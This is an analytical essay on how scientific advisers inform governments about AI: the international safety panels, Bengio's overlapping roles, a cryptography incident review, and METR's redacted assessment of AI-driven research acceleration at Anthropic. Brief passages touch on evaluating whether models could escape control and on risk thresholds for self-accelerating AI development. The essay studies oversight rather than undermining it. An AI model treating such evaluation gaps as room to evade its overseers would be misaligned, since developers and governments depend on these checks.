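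The report cannot recommend specific policies, but its authors still decide what governments will read about. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, where they thought careful analysis would be most valuable. They left wider concerns to others, such as the UN panel. This was a sensible way to divide the work, but someone who worries most about discrimination would have divided it differently.

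The authors also decide what counts as evidence. According to Bommasani, they may use work that has not been peer reviewed if they judge it original, influential and open about its methods and limitations. Requiring peer review would exclude much of what is known about new models, because journals are slow. Even annual editions are too slow to include some results. OpenAI announced striking test results for its o3 model just after the writers finished the 2025 edition, and Bengio, as chair, had to add a note about them. The team has since published updates between editions, beginning with Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

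### Who writes for the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025, when it adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The secretary-general invites applications and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints to serve as individuals for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, UN employees may not serve, and members must keep declaring their financial, professional and personal interests. Secretary-General António Guterres chose from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

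The 40 members write the text themselves. Bengio described the process at a briefing to the Assembly in June 2026 (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript). The members split into seven working groups and could read one another's drafts. At the end, each could sign off the report or have a disagreement printed at the back. No member recorded a disagreement, and none could have vetoed the text. Governments may question the co-chairs up to twice a year but do not edit the report. Bengio said that the panel might later set up a way to consult outside experts. The panel was appointed in February and had less than five months to prepare its preliminary report of 1 July. A full report is due in 2027.

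The preliminary report expresses "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, told the Assembly that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center". She said delegates would therefore be getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Critics have long said the same about the IPCC.

Ressa's remark may also lead readers to assume that the members' private views are more alarming than the text. Some may be, but other members may have accepted warnings they thought too strong. Signed dissents, which Zeynep Pamuk has proposed, would let readers find out. The panel has a procedure for dissent, but it helps readers only if members use it.

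The Assembly also confined the UN panel to "the non-military domain", a limit that the Safety Report does not share. In a section on its mandate, the panel explains that it therefore left out autonomous weapons and military chemical and biological misuse, though it does discuss misuse by "non-State actors". The panel could thus consider a case in which the minister's AI model helped a lone terrorist to make a virus, but not one in which the model helped an army to make the same virus. This distinction has a diplomatic rather than a scientific basis, and in June the Russian delegate reminded the co-chairs to respect it. The panel was right to state the limit in its report, because readers could otherwise take its silence about armies as a sign that they pose little danger.

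### Passages that come close to advice

The United Nations panel describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". Several passages in its preliminary report nevertheless tell governments something about what to do:

| What the panel writes | The judgement behind it | What would leave the choice open |
|---|---|---|
| Getting AI's benefits while limiting its risks "requires good governance" | Hardly any, since nobody asks for bad governance | The sentence can stay as it is |
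| Using AI safely in education and mental health needs "dedicated investments and policies" | The results are worth the money | What each investment would cost and achieve |
| A "balanced approach" would combine binding laws with voluntary measures | Voluntary measures alone are not enough | What is known about each type of measure, alone and combined |
| A UN platform is "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists | Permanent talks open to every country are worth having | The strengths and weaknesses of each possible venue |

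The third passage is the most doubtful. A government that prefers voluntary commitments would regard it as a recommendation, and the panel has little evidence to offer in reply. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that they rarely include a way to measure whether they work. Elsewhere in the report, it admits that evidence of their effectiveness "remains thin".

The fourth passage is awkward because a panel appointed by the United Nations is proposing a job for the UN. Its members are not UN employees, so they have less at stake than the astronomers who recommended saving the Hubble telescope. The panel also lists other venues, including the AI summits and the standards bodies, but calls them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It mentions no drawback of its own suggestion, such as the difficulty of getting 193 countries to agree.

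The Safety Report follows its rule more closely. It states that layering several safeguards makes AI systems more robust, which is a testable technical claim. It also lists ways to make society more resilient, such as strengthening critical infrastructure and building tools to detect AI-generated content. An official could treat this as a list of things to do, but the report does not say who should pay for them or whether they should be compulsory. The plainest policy statements in the 2026 edition are in two forewords by politicians, which follow Bengio's own. In one, Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, calls fair access to computing power and data "essential", which readers are unlikely to mistake for a scientific finding.

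Governments disagree on where the line between informing and recommending should be. At the June briefing Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". India endorsed that statement and then asked the panel to avoid "policy prescription". The European Union and Britain each asked how the panel would tell governments that the evidence warranted action without exceeding its mandate. Bengio replied that the panel made no recommendations because otherwise it "would be very quickly politicized", and Ressa told the delegates that policy was their job.

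Yet Ressa had also told them that "the window to act is open" and that the panel was asking them to act. Bengio had spoken of "the urgency to act now". Neither named a policy, but a call to act rules out at least one policy, waiting for better evidence. Later in the meeting Bengio was more careful, and what he said was consistent with the role of an arbiter. He explained that governments might err by guarding against risks that never materialise or by ignoring risks that do, and that they should consider how much is at stake in each case.

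### What people said at the launch

Guterres introduced the report to journalists on 1 July. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he drew "a single lesson" from the report, that the longer AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and the public would have over it. He told governments, "Do not wait." He then left the room, "in full respect for the Panel's independence", so that the co-chairs could present their findings. This was careful boundary work, since the secretary-general, a political official, presented the advice as his own.

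The press release was less carefully worded. The United Nations (2026) quoted Guterres as saying that the report's message was clear and that "the cost of waiting is rising". He was attributing to the scientists much the same advice he had given journalists in his own name. Ressa said in the same release that the risks "are too high", a judgment that depends on how much risk a person will accept. Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which is true and close to what the panel wrote about AI agents. But a guarantee is a very demanding standard, and what listeners conclude from the lack of one depends on whether they think the developer must prove safety or the government must prove danger.

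The non-prescriptive rule limits what the panel writes together, but does much less to limit what its leaders and sponsors say about the report. Many more people will see a few sentences from the launch than will read the report. If the co-chairs want the report to serve governments that disagree with them, they could say which of their remarks express personal values, as Stephen Schneider did.

### The American vote against the panel

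The UN panel met political opposition before it had written anything. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 proposed members, and on 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China.

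The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation not to "regulate or stifle" new technology, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Associated Press reported that she also complained of "the non-transparent way" in which Guterres had chosen the members. She said that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence.

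These are mostly objections to the panel's legitimacy. The panel had no findings for the United States to dispute, and two of its 40 members were American professors. It also has no power to regulate. But the resolution that created it set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel must present its report. A government that opposed any UN role in governing AI could therefore see the panel's scientific work as the first stage of a political process, even though the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy.

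The panel's scientific mandate was not enough to win the support of the United States, which leads in AI and, by the panel's own figures, has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers. A report that the American government rejects can still inform everyone else, but they cannot inspect or restrict most of that computing power.

The United States also declined to back the 2026 Safety Report, which is not a UN project, so UN sponsorship may not be the only obstacle. A Commerce Department official had sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition, but American policy changed between the two editions. Bommasani contrasts Kamala Harris, who as vice president in 2023 wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", with J.D. Vance, who said at the Paris summit in 2025 that he was not there to talk about AI safety. A body with a different sponsor or a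 stricter ban on advice might have met the same refusal. American companies and researchers still helped with the 2026 Safety Report, so it kept some contact with the people who build the technology despite losing the government's support.

Some supporters of the UN panel had reservations too. Ukraine backed the panel but abstained because of the panel's Russian member, who Ukraine said had links to a state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements and publish it, and in June was still asking how they handled them. Publishing the procedure would take little effort and answer part of the complaint about transparency, though it probably would not change the American vote.

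### Bommasani's proposal for NeurIPS

Bommasani distinguishes between summarising evidence and forming a consensus about it. He considers the Safety Report the best summary available, but thinks it can only relay agreements that scientists have reached elsewhere. Preparing it already takes more than 100 people many months, so he would not ask them to form a consensus as well. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to do that instead. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers to it in 2025.

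He suggests starting with trials that need few resources. A working group could look for agreement throughout the year, the conference could invite, for one year, papers on disputed policy questions, and researchers could debate those questions in front of their colleagues, with surveys before and after.

His two sample questions are narrow. The first is which testing methods satisfy the European law that requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to use methods "reflecting the state of the art". Researchers have not agreed on an answer, and the question suits an arbiter well. The second, which researchers also dispute, is whether laws should identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. The Biden administration, for example, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This question is only partly scientific. Researchers can find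 out how well computing power predicts danger, but where to set the threshold depends on how many harmless models a government is willing to burden to catch a dangerous one.

Bommasani expects colleagues to object that politics is not the conference's business and that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that reviewing papers already helps to form scientific consensus, and that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC brought them together. People who disagree about a danger can still agree on how to measure it. A harder problem for him is the AI industry, which provides much of the conference's funding and many of its participants. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, which seems optimistic if the question is which tests the law should impose on the sponsors.

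He wrote the proposal before the UN panel existed. The panel has since done some of what he wanted, as its 40 members negotiated a text they could broadly accept. But a conference could show how opinion divides across thousands of researchers, which neither panel does. This makes the debates and surveys the best part of the proposal. They would be useful even if no consensus emerged, and they would also show the views of people at the extremes. The attendees would not be a random sample of AI experts, so the organisers would have to report who answered the surveys.

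### Which roles the panels fill

The Safety Report mainly acts as a science arbiter. A minister who asks whether it matters if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can learn from the report that nobody can recall the model afterwards and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. The report does not say whether the benefits to research justify this. It also does some of what Jasanoff wants from brokers of scientific alternatives. The 2026 edition includes four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration, so a minister can see that the experts' forecasts leave all four open.

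The UN panel also has an arbiter's mandate, and it mostly keeps to that mandate in its report. In the passages about binding law and a UN platform, the panel acts more like a mild issue advocate. Because it calls its work strictly scientific, those passages carry a small risk of stealth advocacy, even if the members regarded them as common sense.

Neither panel brokers policy options in Pielke's sense. A broker would set out what might happen, including the drawbacks, if a government licensed powerful models, relied on voluntary commitments, or halted development. The Global Dialogue is not designed to do this either. Governments and others meet there for up to two days a year to exchange views, and its co-chairs write a summary. No international body seems to have the job of working out and comparing the consequences of the main policies.

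The non-prescriptive rule allows a panel to compare policy options, as the IPCC did with climate targets in 2014. The UN panel plans a brief on governance instruments and how well they work, which could become a first attempt at such a comparison. Comparing options could also give the Group of 77 much of what it asked for. For example, the panel could compare two ways of giving poorer countries access to computing power, a shared public facility and subsidised access to companies' machines, and explain who would pay for and control each, without recommending either.

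The panel would have little evidence for its brief, and its choice of options would be disputed. The American government would probably object to a list that included a halt, but omitting a halt would hide an option that many AI researchers support. The panel could reduce this problem by letting any government add an option and limiting its own work to assessing what each option would probably do.

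## Which role each kind of AI adviser can credibly hold

The international panels may not recommend policies, but the people who write their reports have other jobs, and some of them campaign. Before trusting an adviser as an arbiter, a minister might ask who sets the adviser's questions, who pays, what evidence the adviser can see, who could catch a mistake, and what the adviser has publicly urged. The last answer varies from person to person. The others depend mostly on the kind of adviser:

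| Adviser | Who sets the question | Who pays | What they can see | Who can check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel chair** | Governments, through the mandate | Governments, for the panel's staff | Published research, and what companies volunteer | Fellow authors, reviewers and readers |
| **Scientist in a government AI institute** | Ministers | Taxpayers | Models that developers agree to share | Colleagues, and outsiders if the institute publishes |
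| **Outside evaluator** | The evaluator and the developer | Mostly donors | Some of a developer's confidential data | The developer, and any second evaluator with the same access |
| **Academic or think-tank researcher** | The researcher and the funder | Universities, foundations, sometimes companies | Mostly published research | Anyone |
| **Campaigner** | The campaign | Donors | Mostly published research | Opponents and journalists |
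| **Company scientist** | The employer | The employer | Nearly everything about the company's own models | Colleagues, and evaluators the company lets in |

### Yoshua Bengio's several roles

Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. He also heads LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI. Although his two panels make no recommendations, in October 2025 he signed a public call for one of the most drastic AI policies proposed, a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that could outthink people at nearly every mental task).

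The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised the call, and more than 1,000 people signed it. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, they wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported it. Stuart Russell, another signatory, described the call more mildly as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. But it would still bar everyone from building superintelligence until both conditions were met, so Bengio was acting as an issue advocate, though an entirely open one.

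Yoshua Bengio tries to keep his roles apart by making clear which one he is speaking in. In *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's interview for the launch of the 2026 Safety Report, he first described the report's finding that companies' ability to manage the risks was improving more slowly than AI itself, which he said "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He later said that an international agreement was in countries' "rational interest", and the article notes that he was speaking as an AI researcher and not as chair. It notes the change of role again where he said he didn't know whether anyone would learn to align AI with human intentions in time.

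There is a good case that this is enough. Bengio states his opinions openly, so readers can allow for them. Governments knew about them, since the General Assembly appointed him to the UN panel four months after he signed the call. Other people also check what he writes. The Safety Report's senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan, who thinks governments should ignore estimates of AI extinction risk, and any of the UN panel's other 39 members could have recorded a disagreement. The 2026 Safety Report includes a scenario in which AI progress stalls, which does not help the case for a ban. And almost every leading AI researcher has an opinion about the danger, so a rule against chairs with opinions would mostly select people who keep quiet about theirs.

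One argument against combining the roles is that audiences may not keep them separate. Journalists interview Bengio at a launch because he chairs the report, and a remark he makes "as a researcher" may lose that label when it is quoted elsewhere. Even his own institute, Mila, mixed the roles a little when it announced the UN panel's report under a headline about its founder and called the project an illustration of Mila's commitment to science for the common good. Pielke objected to Rajendra Pachauri's support for the Kyoto Protocol on similar grounds, since the chair of the IPCC can't temporarily set aside the authority of the office.

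A chair also influences a report in ways that readers cannot learn from a label in an interview. The writers he leads had good reasons to narrow the 2026 Safety Report to emerging risks, but the narrower scope brought it closer to the subject of his campaign.

The ban would last until there was a "broad scientific consensus" on safety, and the obvious places for a government to look for that consensus are the two panels Bengio leads. He would then be helping to judge whether to lift a ban he had called for. He also has a professional interest in the answer, since he said of the call that new systems should be "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is roughly the kind of system LawZero hopes to design.

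None of this suggests that Bengio has distorted a finding, and his signature does not seem to have reduced support for the panels so far. The American government objected to the UN panel on other grounds. A minister can reasonably rely on the reports he chairs for what AI can do now, because many people with different opinions have checked the text. But if governments ever adopted the ban, somebody else should chair the panel that decides whether its conditions have been met.

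### Scientists inside government

A scientist in a government AI institute looks more like Pielke's science arbiter. Ministers set the questions, taxpayers fund the work, and civil service rules limit campaigning. If a minister deciding about an AI model wants to know whether its safeguards work, the scientist can test them and report the result without having to please donors or subscribers.

The drawback is that the government also decides which questions matter. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers were entitled to do this, but the institute's silence on bias is now no evidence of whether bias is a problem. A government can also keep its scientists' methods secret, as the White House did with its testing framework. People who distrust the government then cannot check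 the results, however good the scientists are.

These institutes are also less separate from outside evaluators than they might appear. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists the British institute as a partner and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Such cooperation is sensible when few people have the skills, but a minister who asked the British institute to check METR's work would be relying on one of METR's partners.

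Scientists in government can also credibly broker options if ministers ask them to, since they can find out what the law allows and what inspectors could enforce. They are badly placed to be open advocates, because a civil servant who campaigns publicly for a halt will probably have to resign. Campaigning quietly inside the ministry would make them stealth advocates.

### A cryptography review that went well

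In November 2026 outside experts gave an unusually clear example of arbitration. Lattice cryptography protects data with mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions, which cryptographers hope even quantum computers cannot solve. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on these problems. On 16 November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers new results, including a quantum algorithm that attacks some of these problems much faster than anyone had expected. Users needed to know whether the standards were still safe.

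The cryptographers responded two weeks later in the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). They found that the new attack, when used against the two standards, needs "vastly more computation than the best previously known attacks". Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

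They also explained why the result still mattered. If designers strengthen a lattice system by enlarging each component, the computation needed for the new attack grows much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep each component at a fixed size and add more components instead, so the attack gains less of an advantage. CIRG expected other researchers to improve the attack, and said nobody yet knew whether improvements would reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

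The reviewers had acted as arbiters up to this point, but they then made recommendations. They urged organisations to keep adopting the new standards, to choose the highest level of security they could support, and to design systems so that a broken scheme could be replaced quickly. They asked standards bodies to approve more varied designs "even at some cost in efficiency". They also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them.

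A strict arbiter would have left all this out, but the recommendations probably did little harm to the reviewers' credibility. Nearly everyone wants their bank details to stay secret, so this case is close to Pielke's tornado example. The remark about efficiency involves a small value judgement, which the reviewers stated openly.

Other people could also check the results. Anthropic published its mathematics on the day of the assessment. A day later Ryan (2026), a cryptographer at the security company Trail of Bits, agreed in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice cryptography.

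The publicity went less well. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes several days of rumours before the release, started by a speculative article in *Nature*. When a website listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement, people took the group's existence as evidence of a disaster. Knodel blames commentators for not waiting. Setting up such groups well before anyone needs them could also help, because their appearance would not then be news.

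### METR's work inside Anthropic

METR asked a harder question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and had much less freedom to show its evidence. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, developers may have little time to notice a danger and respond.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and test results. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration.

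METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with its terms of access. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was removed. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other companies accelerate. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

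Readers know roughly what evidence was redacted but cannot judge it for themselves, which matters because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. A pathologist who disagreed with Dow's count of rat tumours could look at the slides, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can examine the redacted evidence.

The access did let METR catch something that outsiders would have missed. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from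 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This is useful arbitration. "Not yet by a factor of 2" and "roughly two" are numerically close, but the first sounds reassuring and the second sounds like a warning. The minister would want to know that a company had chosen the reassuring version.

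Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the job. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. METR has only about 35employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost it a great deal. Some of its money has come indirectly from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its regulator, Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

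METR's record answers part of this. In May 2026, before Anthropic gave it employee-like access, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report by the company and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Some of METR's November findings, which came after Gyges wrote the essay in September, were also unwelcome. Anthropic has little financial hold over METR, since donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial condition, but it does not fully meet the operational one, because it cannot do this work unless Anthropic gives it access.

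Besides arbitrating, METR has sent the American government comments on proposed AI rules, and its president testified to the Senate in September 2026. In 2023 it helped promote the idea that developers should adopt stronger safeguards when their models reach set levels of ability, and according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it still helps companies write such policies. It therefore judges whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in a type of policy that it helped invent. This gives METR a reason to want such policies to look workable, though its finding that Anthropic may have missed a threshold did not make them look more workable.

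Some questions are also not ready for an arbiter. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which gives her own opinion. An auditor checks a company's accounts against agreed rules. But AI developers do not make claims about loss of control in a standard form that anyone can verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. If an evaluator still announces that a model is safe, the public is relying on the evaluator's judgement and not on an audit.

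METR can credibly tell a minister what a model did in a test and whether a company's public statements match its private data. When it says that the risk of catastrophe is low, that is an informed opinion, and the minister should want another adviser's view as well.

### Academics, think tanks and what they cite

Academics and think-tank researchers usually choose their own questions and work from published evidence, so almost anyone can check their work. They can take up any of Pielke's roles, sometimes more than one. In 2023 TIME profiled Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She spent much of her time explaining technical matters to officials, as a science arbiter would. She also argued for going beyond voluntary promises from companies, which is advocacy.

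Whittlestone wanted to take extreme risks seriously without industry ties that might compromise her. She also worried publicly that extreme risks were getting too much attention and that inequality and disinformation were getting too little, which is a better sign of her independence. Attention to extreme risks benefited her own field, so officials had some reason to believe her.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which organisations act as brokers by counting the sources they cite in written public comments. American agencies usually invite such comments when they plan a rule. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI rules and requests for information from ten agencies. They used AI to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared comments of equal length. A business comment of typical length cited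 about four sources.

| Who commented | Citations compared with a business | Share of cited research that was their own | Role the study suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Universities** | 2.4 times | 40% | Science arbiter |
| **Civil society groups** | 2.3 times | 14% | Honest broker |
| **Government bodies** | 2.2 times | 16% | Science arbiter |
| **Trade associations** | 1.7 times | 2% | Issue advocate |
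| **Businesses** | (the baseline) | 16% | Issue advocate |
| **Individuals** | 0.6 times | (not given) | (none) |

Tran and colleagues reason that civil society groups cite many kinds of evidence and so leave many options open, while businesses rely on their status and experience. Their argument fails because, as they acknowledge, their data "do not record which options a comment endorses". A campaign group could cite fifty papers in support of a ban, while a company could cite nothing and fairly set out four ways to write the rule. The study's measure would then make the campaign group look like the honest broker and the company like the advocate. The study also does not examine how commenters used each source, so a citation counts equally whether the commenter relied on it or attacked it.

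To identify brokers, someone would have to record which policies each comment discusses, which one it favours and whether it mentions that policy's drawbacks. This would take more judgement than counting citations, but Tran and colleagues have already collected the comments.

Companies often ask for evidence-based policy, and they know more about their models than anyone else, but they supplied agencies with fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Some of their evidence may be confidential, and some may appear on company websites, which the study did not count as research.

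About 56 percent of the commenters examined for self-citation cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for more than half of all the self-citations. Universities cited their own research far more often than businesses did, according to Tran and colleagues' figures, although their discussion says businesses do so most often. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities. An expert's own paper may be the best one available, but an official should notice when a long list of sources comes mostly from one laboratory.

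Academics' influence also depends on who already knows them. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, traced 230,737 papers that international organisations had cited. In climate modelling, 258 people, or 0.6 percent of the cited scientists, produced 30 percent of the cited work, and 97 of them had written for the IPCC. When the researchers paired these scientists' papers with others on nearly identical subjects, they found that organisations had cited 50 percent of the influential scientists' papers and 28 percent of the others. Influence was more spread out in data science and AI, where 3.5 percent of scientists produced 30 percent of the cited work. The data end in 2023 and cover far more than AI safety, but they suggest that governments have less excuse in AI than in climate science for giving several important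 roles to one person.

### The charge of stealth advocacy

ControlAI openly campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, so its staff are issue advocates. They can still be right about the evidence, but a minister would be wise to check it with someone else. A more serious accusation is that some advisers present themselves as neutral experts while trying to steer officials towards a policy.

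In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that this network was directing Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing. They also said that licensing powerful models, which some people in the network favoured, would protect the leading companies from competitors.

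In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a related charge against Anthropic, accusing it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening the public to obtain rules that would hold back smaller rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this and pointed out that the California law the company had supported exempted smaller developers.

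The fellows' defenders can say that outside bodies have long paid for experts to work in Congress, which has few of its own. Technology companies have also helped to pay for AI fellows, and the member of Congress remains free to ignore the advice. These are fair replies to the suggestion that the arrangement was unusual, but they do not show that the advice was neutral.

The better reply to the charge is that a funder's opinions are not evidence of what a fellow told a senator. Proof would require something like a memo in which someone who wanted licensing for other reasons claimed that science requires it. Politico documented money and connections, which justify looking for such evidence but can't replace it. The same test should apply to the authors with industry ties who called for a high standard of evidence before regulation.

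Sacks's charge is even weaker as an accusation of stealth advocacy, because a company that publicly supports a law is advocating openly, whatever its motives. If its warnings also help its business, people have reason to check them but not to think they are false.

The best support for the charge comes from people who share the fear of AI. Nate Soares and the head of CeSIA both complain that colleagues keep their main worries from officials. Even if an adviser makes no false claim and hides no policy, an official who hears only about biological weapons may support a rule without learning why the adviser really wants it, and may then be puzzled when the adviser asks for much more. An adviser can avoid this by naming the larger worry, even briefly, and saying how speculative it is.

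### Company scientists

Company scientists know the most of any advisers and have seen tests that failed and safeguards that people got round. They also have the least freedom to say what they know, because their employer decides what to publish. The two versions of Anthropic's August report show how much a small change of wording can hide.

Their warnings also attract suspicion. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called it "intellectually dishonest" of Amodei to warn about advanced AI while building it. LeCun worked for a competitor, so his opinion deserves some suspicion as well. Amodei might reply that somebody will build these systems and that careful people should do it. That forecast is convenient for him, but it is not obviously dishonest.

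A company scientist is most useful to a minister as a witness. The minister's arbiter can ask what the company tested, what it did not test and what surprised it. An answer that hurts the employer, such as an admission that a safeguard failed, deserves more trust than a reassuring one. The scientist should not also decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

### Keeping the roles from colliding

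The most obvious remedy is to give different jobs to different bodies. One panel would assess the evidence, another would compare policies, and campaigners would stay outside both. A minister who rejected the second panel's options could then still use the first panel's facts. Jasanoff's cases illustrate the danger that the two panels might stop talking to each other and answer different questions. If the evidence panel measured how often a model helps with easy laboratory tasks, while the policy panel needed to know about hard ones, neither panel would be much use. They could avoid this by agreeing on the questions at the start and writing down who decided what.

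Declaring interests is less demanding, and the UN panel already requires it. But people can declare an interest and still act on it. Declarations also tend to focus on money, although a signature on a petition may be a better guide than a few shares to how someone will read ambiguous evidence. A panel could ask its members to list the AI policies they have publicly supported or opposed in the past five years. This would take an afternoon and apply equally to someone who had called for a ban and someone who had lobbied against regulation.

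Declarations of interest don't show how an interest affected the advice. Signed dissents can, because a member who thought the chair had exaggerated a danger could say where. A panel could encourage dissents by choosing co-chairs who disagree. Bengio's co-chair at the UN, Maria Ressa, also urges governments to act, so she does little to balance him. Experiments on trust suggest that scientists who take sides lose credibility mainly among their opponents. A co-chair who thought the danger overstated would therefore give sceptical governments someone they trusted, and readers would have more reason to believe a sentence that both co-chairs signed. But the panel would work more slowly, and some of its sentences would be vaguer.

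A stricter rule might require the chair of an evidence panel to agree not to sign petitions or promote particular policies while in office, and perhaps for a year before and after. Ordinary members could still campaign, so the British drugs council might have kept David Nutt as a member under a different chair. Under this rule, Bengio would have had to choose in October 2025 between chairing the Safety Report and signing the call for a ban.

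Either the panels would have lost a chair whom more than a hundred experts were willing to work with, or the public would have lost a plain statement of what one of the best-informed people in the world wanted. The rule is probably still worth having for chairs, because other people can sign a petition, and a chair who has signed one cannot easily win back a government that objects. The rule should be short enough that good candidates will accept it, and a chair who comes to believe that disaster is close should be free to resign and say so.

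None of these rules would stop a company from controlling METR's access and evidence. A contract could guarantee an evaluator access for a fixed period, so that the company could not withdraw it after an unwelcome finding. A second evaluator with different funders could examine the same data. Anthropic says it is already working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, though they may not see what METR sees.

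Somebody in government could also read the redacted pages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary for getting a report at all, but supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Regulators of banks and medicines already handle commercial secrets, so a company's fear of helping its rivals is a good reason to withhold evidence from the public, but not from a minister's own scientists. Those scientists could read the full evidence in confidence and tell the minister whether they would have drawn the same conclusion.
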